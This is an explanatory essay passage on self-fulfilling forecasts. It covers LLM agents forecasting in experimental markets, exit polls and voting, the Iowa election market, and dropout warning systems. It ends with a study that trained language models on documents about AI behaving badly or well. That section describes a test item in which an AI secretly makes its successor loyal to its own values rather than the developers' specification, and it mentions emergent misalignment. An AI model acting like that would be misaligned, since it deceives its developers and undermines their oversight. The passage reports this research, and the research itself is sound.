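del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the experiment with six language-model agents in place of the six people. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and kept the instructions close to the original ones. Each agent wrote down its reasoning and then gave a forecast. The agents always saw the full record of prices and their own forecasts, but the researchers varied how much of their earlier reasoning they could reread.

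In the wheat-type markets GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds to reach equilibrium, not much longer than people, while GPT-3.5 took about 25. In the share-type markets GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings and didn't settle, but GPT-4 quickly settled on a price slightly above 60. These results depend on the set-up, since GPT-4 agents that could reread only one earlier round of reasoning failed to converge in either type of market, while those that could reread three or five did.

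An agent's written reasoning can explain little about its forecasts, as one of the GPT-3.5 swings shows. The price had been rising for many rounds, and one agent had just written that it expected a further rise. It then gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one, and the rise stopped. The researchers attributed the lower number to the randomness with which language models choose their words, which they had set high to get varied answers.

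The agents still varied less than people. This matters most in share-type markets, where shared errors move the price. If many firms used the same model to forecast, their mistakes would probably be more alike than those of six students, though the experiment didn't compare a market of identical models with a mixed one. The experiment dates from the spring of 2024, so both models are now old. The original article had been public since 2009, so the models may have learned something about it in training, although GPT-3.5's slow convergence suggests that they weren't simply repeating its results.

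### Voters who already know the result

Elections provide evidence from outside the laboratory. French law forbids anyone to publish exit polls until voting ends on the mainland, at 8 p.m. on Sunday. Until 2005, French territories to the west, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, were still voting at that hour or had not started. A reform moved their vote to Saturday. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses this change to study how knowing the result affects voters.

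They compared the five western territories with four eastern ones, which had always voted before the mainland result was known. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 55% to 64% in the east and from 46% to 65% in the west. If turnout in the west would otherwise have risen as much as in the east, the extra rise of about 10 points is the effect of no longer knowing the result. The more exact estimate is 11 points, and other versions of the calculation give 6 to 18 points.

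This comparison would mislead if something else had raised turnout in the west at the same time. Morton and colleagues therefore repeated it for parliamentary elections, where each district elects its own member and the mainland result matters much less. They found no significant effect. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small one, but they make a general rise in western turnout an unlikely explanation.

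The study shows that a public prediction can change what its readers do. It doesn't show a prediction changing the outcome, because the western territories have only about 1.5% of French voters. Even 11% of them staying at home would be fewer than two in every thousand voters nationally. The television forecasts at 8 p.m. were typically within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final result. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, the reaction function was almost flat, and the forecast came true because its readers were too few to change the result.

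Simon's election depends on how a poll changes the candidates' shares of the vote, not just turnout. The French evidence on vote shares is much weaker than the evidence on turnout. Before the reform, each extra point of a candidate's lead on the mainland went with 1.18 extra points of lead in the western territories, and after it with about 4 points less. Morton and colleagues conclude that western voters had been following the mainland winner before the reform, when they knew who had won.

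That conclusion rests on only 60 observations, from five territories in twelve rounds of voting. Only four rounds came after the reform, and the mainland leads in them ranged from about 1.5 to 6 points. The conservative Nicolas Sarkozy had the larger leads in 2007, and the socialist François Hollande had the smaller ones in 2012. If the western territories preferred Hollande to Sarkozy, the relationship would have been negative whatever voters knew about the result. The data also can't show whether voters switched to the winner or the loser's supporters stayed at home, as Morton and colleagues acknowledge.

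### Bandwagons and underdogs

Studies of other elections disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) describes two natural experiments with opposite results. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults delayed some voters until after officials had announced the first results. These voters moved towards the leader, a bandwagon effect. In India, a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states, and trailing parties did better where voters could still see polls, an underdog effect.

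Both effects may occur in the same election and offset each other. Suppose a candidate would get 55% without a poll. If a poll draws 6% of all voters to him and drives another 5% away, he gets 56%. A pollster who published 55% would be wrong by one point, although 11% of the electorate had changed sides. The pollster needs to know only the difference in size between the two groups, but psychologists studying why people switch have to study each group separately.

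Lammers and colleagues surveyed about a thousand Polish voters a month before the 2019 parliamentary election, asking how they intended to vote, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. The voters also took a quiz on Polish politics and answered questions about fairness and other motives. Those who knew less about politics were more likely to switch from trailing to leading parties, while those who cared more about equal outcomes were more likely to switch the other way. Wanting to be on the winning side, the usual explanation of the bandwagon effect, was not the main factor. Two further experiments manipulated expertise and concern for fairness in simulated elections in the United States and the European Union, and both factors had the expected effects.

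If this is right, one number cannot describe how voters react to polls. A well-informed electorate that feels sorry for a badly beaten party would have a different reaction function from one that knows little about the candidates. A pollster couldn't safely apply an adjustment from one country or election to another. Participants had nothing at stake in the simulated elections, so the results are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

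These studies support the assumption that public predictions affect votes. None of them measured the vote after several different published figures, so none can be used to draw the curve in Simon's graph and see whether it jumps.

### The Iowa market of 1988

A market can also produce a forecast. Economists and a political scientist at the University of Iowa opened a market in shares of the candidates in the 1988 American presidential election. A trader paid $2.50 for a set of one share in each candidate, including one for "Rest-of-Field" (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992, *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*). After the election, each share paid $2.50 times the candidate's fraction of the vote, so a share price of $1.30 corresponded to a forecast of 52%.

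The market ran from June until the morning after the election. Its 192 traders invested an average of about $25 each. Its forecast of George Bush's margin of victory was off by less than one percentage point, which was more accurate than the opinion polls.

The traders were not representative of the country. University lawyers worried about gambling and securities laws, so only members of the university could take part. Most were men, many were business students, and 46% called themselves Republicans, against 31% in a national poll at the time. Their political preferences also affected their judgement. Forsythe and colleagues attribute the market's accuracy to a smaller group of traders who were relatively free of this bias and kept buying and selling near the equilibrium price. In this explanation, the less biased traders corrected the others' errors by trading with them, whereas in Muth's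 model errors cancel out.

The result shows that a prediction can be right even when the people who make it can see it. It is weak evidence about forecasts that move votes, because the traders who saw the prices were far too few to affect a national election, and to other voters the forecast was almost private. The result also comes from a single election, and a polling firm could come that close once by luck.

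The design is still relevant to the 1954 argument, because in principle a market could find the correct public prediction even if everybody read it. In the earlier example, a candidate would get 55% without a poll, and a mild underdog effect lowers his vote when people see him ahead. If shares traded at $1.375, implying 55%, and voters reacted to that price, he would get 53% and each share would pay $1.325. Traders who expected this would sell until the price implied about 53.6%, the figure that comes true when published. No forecaster has to work out the reaction function, though the traders collectively need a fair idea of it. In the election with no correct poll, no price could settle this way.

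### Warnings about school dropouts

Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating, so that staff can help them graduate.

There may be no correct prediction for such a system to make. Suppose that 60% of a group of pupils would graduate without help and 70% with it, and that staff help whenever the predicted chance is below 65%. If the system predicts 60%, staff help and 70% graduate. If developers then refit it to the new results, it predicts 70%, staff stop helping, and 60% graduate. The cutoff makes the outcome jump, as in the election with no correct poll.

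In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and three colleagues studied nearly a decade of data from the state's system for predicting which pupils will drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. Its predictions may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

The two findings are consistent, because the system would have looked less accurate if help had rescued many of the pupils it rated as high risks. A school authority that judges a warning system by its accuracy may therefore prefer one that nobody acts on. Hiding a few warnings at random, as in the counterfactual design for AI oracles, would properly measure the effect of the warnings, but some pupils would go without help they might need.

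Perdomo and colleagues also argue that schools may not need individual predictions to decide which pupils to help. Dropping out depends so much on a pupil's surroundings, such as the school and district, that information about those surroundings can direct help just as efficiently. More accurate individual predictions would then add little.

### Forecasts that AI systems learn from

Developers train language models on text that includes a great deal of writing about AI, much of it predicting or imagining that AI systems will deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models from scratch on different collections of text. The models had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, which is small by current standards.

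The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI and most passages about evil machines. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents included news articles, research papers and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI always behaves badly in the documents given to one model and always behaves well in those given to the other.

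The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer, meaning one that goes against what the AI's developers or users want. In one question, taken from *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts the development of advanced AI, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to its own values. The researchers had written thousands of matching documents for each of about 2,700 questions and none for the other 1,503.

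| Training text | Misaligned answers where documents matched | Misaligned answers on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, which carried over to questions that no document covered. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six points, from 45% to 51%, and did not raise it on the other questions. Because a model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned one half of the time, this rise might mean that the model had become less decided, not that it had come to favour bad behaviour.

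The comparison with the filtered text is more relevant to the worry about existing writing. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the misaligned answers by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed neutral writing about AI as well as gloomy forecasts, so the model trained on the filtered text knew less about AI systems in general, and predictions alone can't explain the gap.

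Developers normally train a model further after this first stage to make it helpful and safe, which weakened the effects but didn't remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, the reverse of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct bad behaviour more easily if a model has learned to recognize it. However, when they added documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of the first stage, the harm lasted.

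These experiments test whether predictions change outcomes, but through a different mechanism from the one in Merton's bank example, where depositors believe a rumour and act on their fear. A language model told that it is an AI assistant produces what such an assistant would be likely to write, so its prediction about AI systems is nearly the same thing as its own behaviour. The model needn't believe that the forecast is true or want it to be.

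The results can also illustrate a correct public prediction. The two sets of added documents can be treated as forecasts that AI will choose badly 0% and 100% of the time. On the matching questions, they led to bad choices 9% and 51% of the time, respectively. If the rate rose in a straight line between these points, documents showing bad choices about 15.5% of the time would produce a model that chose badly at that same rate, so the forecast would be correct. The main experiments include no such mixture, so they can't show whether the line is straight.

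Choosing between two written answers is very different from deceiving someone during a real task, and the models were too small for more realistic tests. Training each main model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. They also left out several kinds of later training that leading companies use. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by two to four percentage points. It also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to behave badly in general.
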